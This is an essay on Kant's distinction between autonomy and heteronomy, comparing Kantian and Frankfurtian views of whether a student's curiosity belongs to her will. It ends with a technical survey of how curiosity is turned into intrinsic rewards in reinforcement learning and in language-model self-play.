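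The reply is good, but it does not rule out self-deception. Kant holds that people can never be certain of their own motives, so Walschots suggests that self-contentment requires only that a person *believe* he acted from duty. A man might then give to charity in order to feel upright, persuade himself that he gave from duty, and enjoy the feeling, though Walschots would call his contentment unjustified. Kant's argument shows that the man could not get this satisfaction while clearly seeing that he had acted for it, but not that people who feel it acted from duty.

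Garve's objection doesn't prove the opposite either, because satisfaction can regularly follow an action without being its purpose. A woman who finds a lost child is pleased, but the purpose of her search was to find the child, not to feel pleased.

### Whether respect moves the will

Kant calls respect the only moral motive (KpV 5:78), but he also says the motive is the moral law itself (5:88). Scholars disagree about how to reconcile these statements. Walschots (2024), in *Incentives of the Mind*, describes an "intellectualist" reading, whose best-known version comes from Reath's 1989 paper. On this reading, recognising the law is enough to determine the will, and respect is only how this feels to the person. "Affectivist" readers, now the majority, think the feeling helps bring about the action.

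Walschots defends a version of the second view. He traces Kant's term for a motive to Alexander Baumgarten, whose textbook Kant used in his lectures. For Baumgarten, an "impelling cause" encourages an effect without making it necessary. On Walschots's account, a person who recognises the law necessarily feels respect, which gives her a ground for desiring to act as the law requires. She can still choose otherwise, as a scoundrel does despite feeling respect.

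If Walschots is right, a feeling comes before the desire to act even in the moral case. In his example, someone sees another person drinking coffee, remembers enjoying it and wants a cup. Here too a thought produces a feeling, which leads to a desire. A test based only on whether the feeling came before the desire would therefore put respect in the same class as the wish for coffee.

The test must instead be whether the feeling precedes the principle or follows from it. The thought of coffee gives a person no reason to drink it unless she expects to enjoy it or wants it for something else. Recognizing that she owes someone the truth already gives her a reason, and respect follows from that recognition. Kant makes this distinction at 6:399, where he says that pathological feeling precedes the idea of the law and moral feeling can only follow it. This test gives the same result on both readings,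 because the law's validity does not depend on respect, whether respect moves the will or merely accompanies its determination.

The passage on sense-free inclination fits the intellectualist reading more easily, since Kant says there that intellectual pleasure follows a desire that reason has already determined. An affectivist can reply that respect is not a pleasure, as Kant insists at KpV 5:77. Respect could then come between recognizing the law and choosing, and pleasure could come later. In his earlier paper, Walschots similarly places respect before the action and self-contentment after it.

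### Seeing which came first

The order of determination is very hard to detect, even in one's own case. Kant says one reason is that when reason determines a person to act, it affects her just as an expected pleasure would, since both impel her to do something (KpV 5:116–117). She therefore easily mistakes what she is doing for something she passively feels. Kant compares this mistake to an optical illusion that even the most experienced people cannot avoid altogether.

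People also make the opposite mistake of crediting their good conduct to principle when it had another cause. Kant observes at 6:392–393 that a man may be too timid to commit a crime and regard his timidity as virtue. Others lead long and blameless lives because they were lucky enough to escape temptation. Since nobody can be certain of his own motives, Kant requires only that we strive to make the thought of duty a sufficient motive.

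The difficulty of identifying someone's motive helps explain why Kant's examples are so bleak. He chooses people who are grieving or cold because they have no sympathy that could account for what they do. He says at G 4:397 that the motive is much harder to identify when someone also has a direct inclination to do what duty requires. Friedrich Schiller joked that, on Kant's principles, a person can be sure of acting virtuously only if he does his duty with disgust, but Kant chose these examples to make the motive easier to identify.

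Even removing the inclination does not settle whether the second student's principle depends on a desire. Suppose chapter ten is tedious and she finishes it anyway. She may have done so from her duty to cultivate her mind, or from pride in never abandoning a book. If she gives up after three pages, her principle may always have depended on enjoyment, or she may have held the principle for its form and been too tired to act on it.

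## The proper self: why one's own inclinations lie outside the will

If the second student finishes chapter ten because she is proud of never abandoning a book, that pride is her own, just as the first student's curiosity is. Kant does not dispute this, but he holds that a person's inclinations can belong to her without belonging to her will. Towards the end of the *Groundwork*, he explains why by contrasting the person as she appears to herself with what he calls her proper self.

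### What a person ascribes to her will

At G 4:457–458 Kant writes that a human being is his "proper self" only as an intelligence, and that as a human being he is merely the appearance of himself. On Kant's account, a human being does not hold himself responsible for his inclinations or ascribe them to his proper self, which Kant equates with the will. He ascribes to his will only the indulgence he shows them if he lets them influence his maxims at the expense of reason's laws.

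Kant prepares the ground for this a few pages earlier (G 4:451–453):

1. A person did not create herself, so she has to learn from experience what she is like.
2. Experience shows her only how she appears to herself when something affects her.
3. She also finds that she can reason, and reason produces ideas that her senses could never have given her. In reasoning she is active.
4. She must therefore think of herself both as part of the world she experiences and as an intelligence that stands outside it.
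5. Her inclinations belong to what she learns about herself from experience. Her will is her reason put into practice, so it belongs to her as an intelligence.
6. Her will is her proper self, and her inclinations are no part of it.

The student discovered her curiosity at eleven, when she opened a book of puzzles because it was raining and found that she didn't want to stop. She can't discover in the same way whether she will read on tonight, because she has to decide it. Someone who rejects Kant's claim that experience shows us only appearances can still accept this difference between what a person finds in herself and what she decides. Kant mentions indulging inclinations only where this harms the law, presumably because he is discussing blame. The student's policy of reading on does no such harm, but she adopted it, so it is still the work of her will.

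The difference does not yet show that deciding is more truly *her* than wanting is. Kant adds at G 4:448 that reason cannot knowingly let anything else direct its judgments. Suppose a woman adding up a restaurant bill notices that she is hoping for a small total. The hope is hers, but if it affected the total, she would attribute the result to the hope, not to her reckoning. For the purpose of adding up, her own hope is an outside influence. Kant thinks that reason must likewise regard itself as the author of its practical principles.

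The comparison works only if practical principles are like sums. The bill's total is the same whatever she hopes, but it is hard to see what could settle whether she should study algebra or the cello if her wishes can't count. Kant needs a standard for principles that is as independent of wishes as the total is, and he thinks fitness to be a law provides it. So the idea of the proper self relies on his account of lawgiving from outside rather than supporting it.

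The *Critique of Practical Reason* makes it harder to place inclinations outside the self. Kant says there that a man's action, together with all the past that determines it, belongs to the single phenomenon of a character that he "makes for himself" (KpV 5:98). This seems to make his inclinations his own doing too. But Kant then traces the character of people who seem to have been born wicked to evil principles they have freely adopted (5:100), and the *Groundwork* ascribes principles to the will. The passages agree if a man's character consists of his maxims. His character would then include his policy of giving way to his quick temper, but not the temper itself.

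Kant also offers evidence from ordinary life. He claims at G 4:454–455 that even the worst villain, if he is used to reasoning, wishes he were honest and kind when someone shows him examples of honesty and kindness. His inclinations prevent him from becoming so, and he wishes to be free of them. Since getting rid of them would not satisfy any of his desires, Kant concludes that the villain already thinks of himself as a will independent of his inclinations.

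Some villains are surely content. Even if Kant were right about all of them, the example would not cover the student, because she doesn't find her curiosity a burden or want to lose it. The villain regards his greed as something other than himself because he disowns it. But Kant has to exclude the student's curiosity from her proper self even though she welcomes it.

### The turnspit and the automaton

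The student might instead say, without appealing to a self, that she acts freely because the causes of her reading lie within her. Kant attacks this defence at KpV 5:95–97. His targets are philosophers who accept that earlier events determine every action, but call an action free when the determining cause lies inside the agent. They compare such actions to the motion of a projectile, which we call free because nothing outside pushes it in flight, and to that of a clock, which moves its own hands. Human actions likewise come from desires aroused by ideas that our own faculties produce. Kant calls this a "comparative" notion of freedom and a "wretched subterfuge".

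Kant objects that whatever happens in time follows necessarily from what came before, which is no longer in a person's power when she acts. It makes no difference whether the earlier cause was in her or outside her, or whether it was an instinct or an idea of reason. Leibniz had distinguished a material automaton, which is moved by matter, from a spiritual one, which is moved by ideas. Kant says that if our freedom were only that of a spiritual automaton, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once someone has wound it up.

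The last of Kant's four examples comes a few pages later (5:101), in a discussion of God. Kant thinks that if God made human beings and time belonged to things as they really are, a person would be an automaton like those of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who exhibited a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck in the 1730s. Self-consciousness would make the person a thinking automaton, but one that would be deluded if it took its sense of its own spontaneity for freedom. The nearest causes of its movements would be internal, as would a long series of causes behind them, but the last would lie "in a foreign hand".

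For Kant, an action with an internal cause is not thereby free, even if no external cause lies behind it. At 5:94–95 he imagines a being whose existence depends on no foreign cause, so that nothing outside it has ever determined it. It still would not be free, because at every moment it would only be continuing a series that it could not begin. Somebody fired the projectile, wound the turnspit and built the flute player, but that outside origin is not what makes them unfree. A turnspit that had been turning from eternity, with nobody to wind it, would be no freer than an ordinary one.

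Kant's solution is that natural necessity governs only appearances. If we knew all of a man's motives and circumstances, Kant says, we could predict his conduct as certainly as an eclipse and still maintain that he was free (5:99), because the man as he is in himself is not in time. Few philosophers now accept this solution, but one can reject it and still agree that an action's coming from inside a person is not enough to show that the person was free.

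The first student's position is hardly any worse for this, since the second student's sense of duty has a history of causes too.

### Causes and laws

Kant makes two claims that a critic can accept or reject separately. The first is that a will is not free if earlier events determine what it does, even when those events took place inside the agent. The second is that a will does not give itself the law if it adopts a principle because of an inclination.

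A judge who thinks that every human decision has causes stretching back before anyone's birth, and that people are responsible all the same, rejects the claim about causes. She can still say that a colleague who decides cases by how sorry he feels for the parties takes his principle from his pity, and that he ought to go by the law. Her reason does not depend on whether something caused his pity. Her own respect for the law has causes too, but they do not prevent her from going by the law, just as events in the brain of the woman with the restaurant bill do not prevent her from going by the rules of arithmetic.

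Someone else might accept the claim about causes but reject the one about lawgiving. He believes that people make choices that nothing in the past determines, and that the student made one when she decided to follow her curiosity, since she could have gone to bed. He concludes that she is fully the author of her policy. Kant agrees with everything except the conclusion, because he thinks she freely adopted a principle grounded in what she happens to enjoy.

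The charge against the student therefore depends entirely on the claim about lawgiving. To support that claim, Kant must explain what an inclination is and how it can move a person from within without being part of her will.

### Whether inclinations are alien

Chackalackal (2005), in *Kant on Inclinations*, complains that Kant gives inclinations an "alien" status and treats them as irrelevant or even harmful to morality. He overstates this when he cites *Religion* 6:58 for the view that inclinations are evil in themselves and that we must eradicate them, since Kant calls natural inclinations good in that passage. But the complaint about their alien status does not depend on the citation, because an inclination can be harmless, or even welcome, and still lie outside the will.

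Recent philosophers have made the same complaint about Christine Korsgaard's image of "backing up" from a desire. *The Kantian's Desire* (Pendlebury 2025) begins from the 1996 passage containing that image. Suppose that at ten to two the student notices how badly she wants to start the next section. Until then the wish had simply kept her turning pages. Once she notices it, she can ask whether to act on it, and wanting to is no longer enough to settle the question. "Now the impulse doesn't dominate me and now I have a problem," Korsgaard writes. A reflective mind needs a reason before it can go on. Elsewhere in the book, she adds that even someone who regards her desires as her own productions must, when she acts, identify with her principle of choice and not with those desires.

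But people can step back from almost anything. A man can step back from his belief that a bridge is safe, or from his conviction that he owes his brother an apology, and ask whether he is right. Yet both are products of his reason if anything is. So the student's ability to step back from her curiosity does not show that it lies outside her reason, though it does show that she is not simply at its mercy, and that if she acts on it she has adopted it as a ground for acting.

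Tamar Schapiro, another Kantian, goes further and argues that inclinations come from a non-rational part of the agent. Schapiro relies on three observations, which Merritt sets out in *Kant and Psychological Monism*. Inclinations come over us unbidden. We can't remove an unwanted one just by changing our minds. And we don't hold ourselves responsible for having inclinations as we do for acting on them. Schapiro ascribes inclinations to an "inner animal", which sees certain objects as calling for certain responses but has no view about why. She doesn't treat them as mere pushes, because a push is not a motive. A thirsty hiker's inner animal prompts her to drink before she thinks of her dry throat as a reason to do so. It is up to her whether to go along, as it is when a dog pulls on its lead. A person queuing for a roller coaster may judge that it is safe and still feel the impulse to run,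 because her inner animal does not respond to reasons.

This would give Kant a fairly natural way to say that an inclination is the student's own but doesn't belong to her will. The picture fits thirst better than curiosity, though. At ten to two she wants to know whether the converse of the last theorem holds, and no animal could want that. Schapiro allows that the inner animal can acquire a taste for novels through upbringing and experience. But only someone who has followed chapter eight can have this wish. Its content comes from her understanding, even if the wanting comes from something else in her.

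Merritt rejects the division. She reads Kant as a psychological monist, who thinks that an adult's mind is rational throughout. A state is "rational" in this sense if it requires the resources of a rational mind, even if it falls far short of good reasoning. Her evidence is Kant's later definition of inclination as habitual desire. A desire becomes habitual because a person has repeatedly satisfied it in a certain way, and each time an adult does so she acts on a maxim, whether or not she puts it into words. In the *Anthropology* (7:252) Kant compares passion, an especially strong kind of inclination, to a river that digs deeper and deeper into its bed. Merritt applies the image to inclinations generally, since the water is carried along by a channel that it has shaped over the years. The student can therefore be surprised by tonight's curiosity and struggle to shake it off, even though she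 made herself curious by what she did on many earlier nights.

Merritt concludes that people are responsible for having their inclinations, which is hard to reconcile with Kant's statement at G 4:457–458 that a man does not hold himself responsible for his. The two claims are not quite contradictory, because the same sentence makes him responsible for indulging his inclinations. If a habit results from a long series of indulgences, he is responsible for the habit because he is responsible for the indulgences. But something must prompt the first indulgence, before there is any habit. On the wet afternoon with the puzzle book, the student had no maxim about puzzles and first indulged in them because they pleased her.

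Merritt also argues that Kant needs monism to explain why an unwanted inclination can trouble us. Kant's example at *Anthropology* 7:266 is a man with a passion for honour who also wants affection, company and a sound income, and who overlooks the risk his ambition poses to all three. He still feels these other inclinations, and they ought to make him wonder what sort of person he is. Merritt thinks that they could not do this if they were only animal impulses. An inner disturbance does not have to be rational to trouble us, since a surgeon with a tremor worries about what her hand may do without thinking that the tremor reveals anything about her commitments. But the ambitious man ought to be uneasy about himself, and Merritt's account explains that unease better than Schapiro's does.

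On Merritt's account, the student's curiosity expresses who she is because her own maxims helped form it. But her principle is still heteronomous. If she spent those thousand nights reading for the pleasure of finding things out, her habit preserves a material principle, because repeating a principle does not change her ground for holding it.

Pendlebury agrees with Schapiro that inclinations do not originate in reason, but he thinks reason gives them their weight in deliberation. On his reading of Kant, a finite rational will has its own happiness as an end simply by being the will of such a creature. Happiness is a "big end with little ends in it", an orderly satisfaction of one's inclinations over a whole life. Any inclination therefore has a claim to consideration, although it may lose out to other inclinations or to the moral law. Kant says at KpV 5:61 that reason has a commission from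 our sensible nature that it cannot refuse. Pendlebury explains this commission by our neediness. Other animals act on their needs by instinct, but a human being knows that she has a future, so she has to look after her needs as someone with a life to lead.

Pendlebury contrasts this with a creature whose reason has merely been added to its animal nature. It would stop its instincts when they broke the moral law and otherwise ignore them. Such a creature would never deliberate about whether to go to bed, as the student does. On his account, her curiosity and tiredness can count in her deliberation without being judgments of reason. He doubts whether Korsgaard can explain this, since she makes self-determination the whole essence of the will and rejects happiness as one of its necessary ends.

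This reading fits Kant's texts well, but it creates a difficulty that Pendlebury does not try to solve. The charge of heteronomy depends on the premise that a will gives itself only what belongs to it as a will. If concern for her own happiness belongs to the student's will by nature, then a principle of reading because it makes her happy seems to rest on something her will gives itself.

A Kantian could answer that this concern belongs only to finite wills, whereas the moral law holds for God too. But that makes the proper self very thin, since it leaves out even what all human wills have in common. A better answer is that the end of happiness does not determine what anyone should do. It requires the student to consider her wants, but she wants algebra rather than the cello because of her inclination. Her will does not become the source of a want because she must consider it. Her will gives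 her curiosity a place in her deliberation, while the curiosity supplies the object on which her principle depends.

### Frankfurt and the necessities of love

Both answers preserve the student's will by excluding from it whatever distinguishes her from other people. Harry Frankfurt thinks this gets self-government backwards. His view is the main rival to Kant's because he accepts so much of what Kant says about inner causes and unwelcome desires.

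Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, credits Frankfurt's essay "Identification and Externality" with stating very clearly the problem of when an action or a state of mind belongs to a person. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, illustrates his answer with a man who suddenly feels a desire to kill the son he loves. The desire occurs only in the man's own mind, but it is unexpected and revolts him. Frankfurt says that the man does not really want to kill his son and has no reason to fire his pistol, not even a weak reason that stronger ones outweigh. A desire as such does not give anyone a reason. "What it gives him is a problem," Frankfurt writes, almost in Korsgaard's words, and the problem is whether to identify with the desire or to treat it as an outlaw.

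Frankfurt and Kant agree that a desire can be in a person's mind without being hers in the sense that matters. Frankfurt cares even less than Kant about where desires come from. He thinks that causes outside a person's control, or blind chance, might produce someone who is wholehearted in what she wants, and that she would have as much freedom as we can conceive of. On his view, determinism threatens only our power, because it means that we are not omnipotent.

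Kant and Frankfurt disagree about what happens when a person accepts a desire. For Kant, she is indulging something that remains outside her will, whereas for Frankfurt, the desire's force becomes her own, and she is active because only she is moving herself. This acceptance need not be deliberate. Most people accept most of their desires most of the time without noticing it, as does the student, who likes her curiosity.

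Frankfurt's case depends on more than acceptance, because a person can accept a desire that means nothing to her. Someone who flicks a crumb off the table accepts the wish to do so but would not mind losing it. When a person cares about something, she wants to go on wanting it and sees it as a lapse if her interest fades. Love, as Frankfurt uses the word, is a kind of caring that a person cannot start or stop by deciding to. In *Autonomy, Necessity, and Love* (2009), he adds the necessities of love to those of prudence and duty. A person who acts from any of them acts voluntarily but has no real alternative. He distinguishes love from great enjoyment, such as "loving" chocolate ice cream or Chopin's piano music.

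This divides the students who read from curiosity. If the first student merely finds algebra delightful, she does not love it in Frankfurt's sense. But suppose that when her interest flagged, she treated this as a failing and looked for a problem that would revive it. She has tried to imagine giving up mathematics for a career in law and finds that she can't seriously consider it. On Frankfurt's view, her love did not come from reasons, but it gives her reasons, including a reason to read on tonight, and it supplies the kind of final end that practical reasoning needs to have a purpose.

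His case against Kant can now go as follows:

1. Autonomy is self-government, so the authority behind an autonomous person's conduct must come from her.
2. What makes her this person and not another is what she loves and cannot help caring about.
3. A pure will is the same in everyone, because it contains nothing that depends on what anyone loves.
4. The authority of a pure will is therefore nobody's in particular.
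5. A will that nothing personal limited would also have no basis for choosing one life over another.

*Norm-Guided Formation of Cares Without Volitional Necessity* presents the thought in step 5 as the claim that such a will would be too empty to be autonomous. The chapter argues against this claim, holding that people can come to care about things autonomously even though they could have done otherwise. *Betrayal of Love and Volitional Necessity* suggests that Frankfurt brought in love partly to fill a gap in his early theory, which treated the will as a hierarchy of desires and left it indeterminate. It then objects that love cannot fill this gap, because people betray what they love, which should be impossible if love fixed the limits of what a person can will. Kantians are not in a strong position to make this objection, since Kant admits in the *Religion* (6:43) that he cannot explain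 how anyone comes to choose evil.

Frankfurt also argues that morality cannot rest on reason, because we do not respond to sinners as we respond to fools. A man who follows a proof has no choice about accepting it, so his acceptance shows nothing about him. Frankfurt says that reason "is entirely impersonal. It does not reveal character." If immorality were a mistake in reasoning, it would be less personal than we take it to be.

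### What each side assumes about the self

Kant can answer the argument about sinners and fools, because it confuses recognising a moral requirement with acting on it. Reason may compel the villain at G 4:454–455 to acknowledge the law, but Kant says that he acknowledges its authority while breaking it. Whether he acts on the law is up to him, and his choice reveals a good deal about his character.

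The charge that a pure will is nobody's in particular is harder to answer. A Kantian can reply that when two witnesses swear the same oath, each must still keep or break it herself. Likewise, the moral law can be identical for everyone while each person's keeping of it is her own, so step 4 does not follow from step 3. But the Kantian must then concede something to Frankfurt, because this reply implies that the proper self is not a personality. The student cannot express it, find it or be true to it, and Kant says that a person has no further knowledge of herself as an intelligence (G 4:451). Her life differs from other people's because of the inclinations she acts on within the law's limits.

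Frankfurt's self is much easier to recognise, but it is not clear that it can question itself. The man in his example rejects the murderous desire because he loves his son. But a father might love his family's honour above everything and turn his pregnant daughter out of the house. He might do so wholeheartedly, rejecting his remaining tenderness towards her as the first man rejects his desire to kill. Frankfurt can say that the father is making a mistake if he still cares about her more than he admits. If he doesn't, nothing in him counts against what he is doing. On Kant's view, he can still ask whether he could will his principle as a law for everyone, including fathers whose daughter he might have been, and the answer binds him whatever he loves. Frankfurt replies that even a person who knows exactly what the moral law commands must still decide how much to care about it.

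The objection from lawgiving does not depend on where a person's loves come from. The student's love of mathematics might be wholehearted, lifelong and entirely her own in origin, and her principle would still depend on an attachment that another rational being could lack. A Kantian might instead return to Vaucanson and imagine an engineer who builds a person with wholehearted loves already installed. That example troubles only those who accept Kant's claim about causes, and Frankfurt has said that the origin of someone's loves does not matter.

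Her case would be different if she loved mathematics because it deserves to be loved. In *Love, Freedom, and Morality in Kant and Dietrich von Hildebrand*, Lu (2017) argues against Kant that love is a response to value and not a mere inclination. This would connect her love with something that reason might recognise, as would a belief in rational insight into goodness. Frankfurt cannot use this defence, because he holds that children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, rather than loved for their value.

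Kantians can accept Frankfurt's distinction between desires that are a person's own and desires that merely occur in her. *Why be yourself?* explains it in Kantian terms. We have reason to respect someone's desires because that is a way of respecting her, so it matters whether they really are hers. By this account, the student and her friends should take her love of algebra more seriously than they would take a compulsion to count the stairs. But the desire matters because of the person who has it, and it is not the source of the law that requires her and others to respect persons.

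A Kantian also cannot exempt private life from the moral law and leave it to love. Velleman, in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, observes that consequentialism, which judges conduct by its results, can tell people to stop thinking about results if that would produce better ones. Kant's theory can't exempt people's thinking from its requirements in this way, because those requirements apply to practical thought itself. A mother may read to her child out of love without ever thinking about duty, but she must still act on a maxim that she could will as a law.

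Perhaps Kant and Frankfurt are not describing the same thing. The unifying thesis of Velleman's collection *Self to Self* is that "the self" does not refer to any single entity. If so, the student's love of mathematics can belong to the self that her friends would miss, while the self responsible for leaving a sick flatmate alone is her capacity to act on principle. This removes some of the disagreement, but Kant and Frankfurt still disagree about autonomy, because each wants to say which self governs. Kant has to assume that a capacity she shares with every rational being can be more properly herself than anything that distinguishes her from them, while Frankfurt has to assume that a love she did not choose and cannot give up is not one more thing that governs her.

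## How curiosity is computed in artificial agents

To build something like the first student's curiosity into a machine, an engineer has to turn it into a number. Most attempts use reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers call some of these rewards intrinsic, and the survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does his mathematics homework because he finds it interesting.

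### Policy and reward function

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed a learning program, or agent, in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a goal in the room furthest from the start. At every step, the agent is in some *state* (its current situation) and receives an image of what is in front of it. It then takes one of four *actions*: move forward, turn its view 15 degrees left, turn it 15 degrees right, or do nothing.

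The *policy* is the part of the agent that selects actions and that training changes. Here it is a neural network, whose many adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what happens to the agent into a number. In the maze, the rule gives 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In symbols, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the highest expected total reward:

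$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

The reward affects the policy only through the adjustments made during training. In the usual design, the policy takes in the state and outputs an action, and the reward is not among its inputs. Once training has ended, an engineer can delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior.

An untrained agent moves more or less at random. In one maze where the goal was the only source of reward, the agent did not find it in any trial, so the algorithm had no success to reinforce. Engineers deal with this by adding an intrinsic reward $i_t$, which comes from the agent's own learning or predictions, to the task's extrinsic reward $e_t$, so that the total reward is $r_t = e_t + i_t$. With an intrinsic reward added in the same maze, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

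### Novelty

One kind of intrinsic reward is for reaching states that the agent has seldom visited. If $n(s)$ is the number of times it has been in state $s$, two common formulas are

$$i_t = \frac{1}{n(s)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad i_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

Both give a reward of 1 for the first visit. For the hundredth visit, the first formula gives 0.01 and the second 0.1.

Counting works when there are few states, such as the squares of a small board. It fails when each state is an image, because an agent hardly ever receives exactly the same image twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the count with a measure of unfamiliarity that uses two neural networks. The target network turns any image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$. Its parameters are random and never change, so the output means nothing, but the same image always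 produces the same output. The predictor network learns to reproduce this output for the images the agent receives, and its error is the reward:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat f(x_t) - f(x_t) \rVert^2$$

The predictor makes small errors on images like those it has trained on and large errors on unfamiliar ones, so the reward is high in new places and falls as they become familiar.

The researchers tested this on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. Agents trained on the novelty reward alone consistently found more than half of the first level's 24 rooms. The best agent, which was also trained on the game's points, often found 22. One weakness of the method, according to *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), is that how fast the reward falls depends on the details of the predictor's training, whereas a count-based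 reward falls at a known rate. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) adds that the predictor eventually generalises so well that the reward disappears.

### Prediction error

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, rewarded an agent for being wrong about the consequences of its own actions. They divided the agent into a policy and a separate reward generator, which works as follows:

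1. It turns the state before the action and the state after it into short numerical descriptions, $\phi(s_t)$ and $\phi(s_{t+1})$.
2. A model predicts the later description from the earlier one and the action.
3. The reward is the squared distance between the prediction $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$ and what actually followed, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

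The reward depends heavily on what the descriptions in step 1 include. If the model had to predict every pixel, an agent watching leaves move in the wind would keep making large errors and so keep receiving a large reward. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the descriptions on the task of inferring the agent's action from two successive states. The movement of the leaves doesn't help with that task, so training does not push the descriptions to include it.

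Burda and colleagues trained agents on this kind of reward alone in 54 environments. Agents using Pathak's descriptions outscored a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, although points played no part in their training. One version, which used random descriptions and many more parallel copies of the game, got through 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros*. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in the table-tennis game *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the game program malfunctioned. In a few games, though, the agents did worse than random play. The researchers suggest that curiosity works so well in most games because designers make them keep showing players something new.

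### Learning progress

Years earlier, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, had rewarded a robot for the rate at which its errors were falling. If $\bar e_t$ is the robot's average recent error on some kind of activity and $\bar e_{t-\tau}$ is the average a little earlier, the reward is

$$i_t = \bar e_{t-\tau} - \bar e_t$$

The reward is based on the change between two averages of the robot's errors, typically taken over about 25 errors each and 15 attempts apart. It is positive if the errors are falling and negative if they are growing.

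The formula works only if both averages concern the same kind of activity. Suppose a robot that has been failing to grasp a ball, with an average error of 0.90, switches to tracking a light, with an average error of 0.02. Subtracting the second error from the first would give progress of 0.88, although the robot has learned nothing, and a robot trained on this reward would keep switching between activities. To prevent this, Oudeyer and colleagues had their robot divide its experience into regions of similar situations, with a separate record of errors for each. A region splits in two when it contains too many examples. When they placed the robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate, it first spent its time on what was easy to learn, then moved on to harder activities, and avoided situations in which it could learn nothing.

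### The noisy TV

Suppose an agent has three activities to choose from and has tried each equally often. It has mastered the first, is making progress on the second, and can make none on the third because the outcome is random.

| Activity | Earlier error | Current error | Prediction-error reward | Learning-progress reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Learnable | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
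| Noise | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Visit counts would give all three activities the same reward. An agent that maximises prediction error will choose the noise and keep choosing it, because practice does not reduce the error. An agent that maximises learning progress will choose the learnable activity. When its error there stops falling, perhaps at 0.05, the reward drops to zero and the agent has no more reason to practise that activity than one it has already mastered.

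Engineers call the failure of the first agent the noisy-TV problem, after the example of an agent in front of a television showing static. Nobody can predict the next frame, so the agent keeps earning a reward for prediction error. Counting visits doesn't help either, because almost every frame is new. Even an agent with a perfect model would keep earning the reward, since the remaining error comes from the randomness of the world and not the agent's ignorance. Outcomes that are merely unpredictable to the agent can have the same effect. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that might keep running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce follows the laws of mechanics, but the robot's sensors don't register enough information to predict it.

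Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. This drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. Pathak's descriptions did not solve the problem, because they omit leaves that move whatever the agent does, but here the agent itself changed the channel.

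Random network distillation avoids part of the problem, because the predictor only has to predict the target network's output for an image, and that output is fixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses another remedy, which is to reward information gain, roughly how much an observation changes the agent's model of the world. Rewarding learning progress deals with the problem directly, but learning progress is hard to measure. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no known computationally feasible way to measure it. Oudeyer's robot had done so with a handful of sensors, but agents that see the world as images face far too many possible situations to track progress in the same way.

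### Language models that set their own problems

*Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* reports Oudeyer and Kaplan's distinction between intrinsic rewards based on what an agent can predict and those based on what it can do. Most recent work on language models uses the second kind. A model writes problems, tries to solve them, and receives a reward for writing problems that suit its current ability.

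In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model to act as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes short computer programs, which the system turns into three kinds of problems. The solver must predict a program's output from its input, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the programs and checks the answers. The system started with only a model already trained on human text and code, and one program that returns its input unchanged.

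The solver's reward is 1 for a correct answer. To calculate the proposer's reward, the system has the solver attempt the problem several times and takes the fraction of successes, $\bar r$:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver makes eight attempts at a problem, the proposer receives no reward when all or none succeed, 0.5 when four succeed, and 0.875 when only one does. The formula therefore gives the highest reward to the hardest problem that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues write that problems of moderate difficulty receive the most.

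Training a coding model with 7 billion parameters in this way raised its average score on tests of coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, without any problems written by people. When the researchers trained only the solver and left the proposer untrained, the average for a related model fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Most of the improvement therefore evidently came from practising on problems with checkable answers, rather than from rewarding the proposer for choosing the right ones.

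Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer as maximising the model's learning progress, but a solve rate, like prediction error, measures performance at one moment and doesn't show whether the solver is improving. Suppose a program performs a long, scrambled calculation and returns 0 or 1. If the solver can only guess, it will be right about half the time, and the proposer will receive a reward of about 0.5 whether or not the solver ever improves. The system runs every program twice and rejects those whose output changes, which excludes most random programs. But a deterministic program can still be as unpredictable to the solver as the wall was to the robot.

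Several systems from 2026 also reward difficulty. In *Skill Self-Play* (2026), the proposer's basic score is $1 - 2|v - 0.5|$, where $v$ is the solver's success rate. The score peaks at 1 when the solver succeeds half the time, even if it succeeds only by chance, as in guessing a coin toss. The paper reports that proposers trained on this score alone often produce ill-posed or unsolvable tasks that only look difficult, so the system withholds the reward from any task that fails a quality check. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) applies a similar method to long tasks with many subtasks. It trains the proposer and solver in turn, keeping the solver fixed during the proposer's training and estimating its success rate from eight attempts. As the solver improves, old tasks become too easy to earn much reward, which pushes the proposer towards longer sequences.

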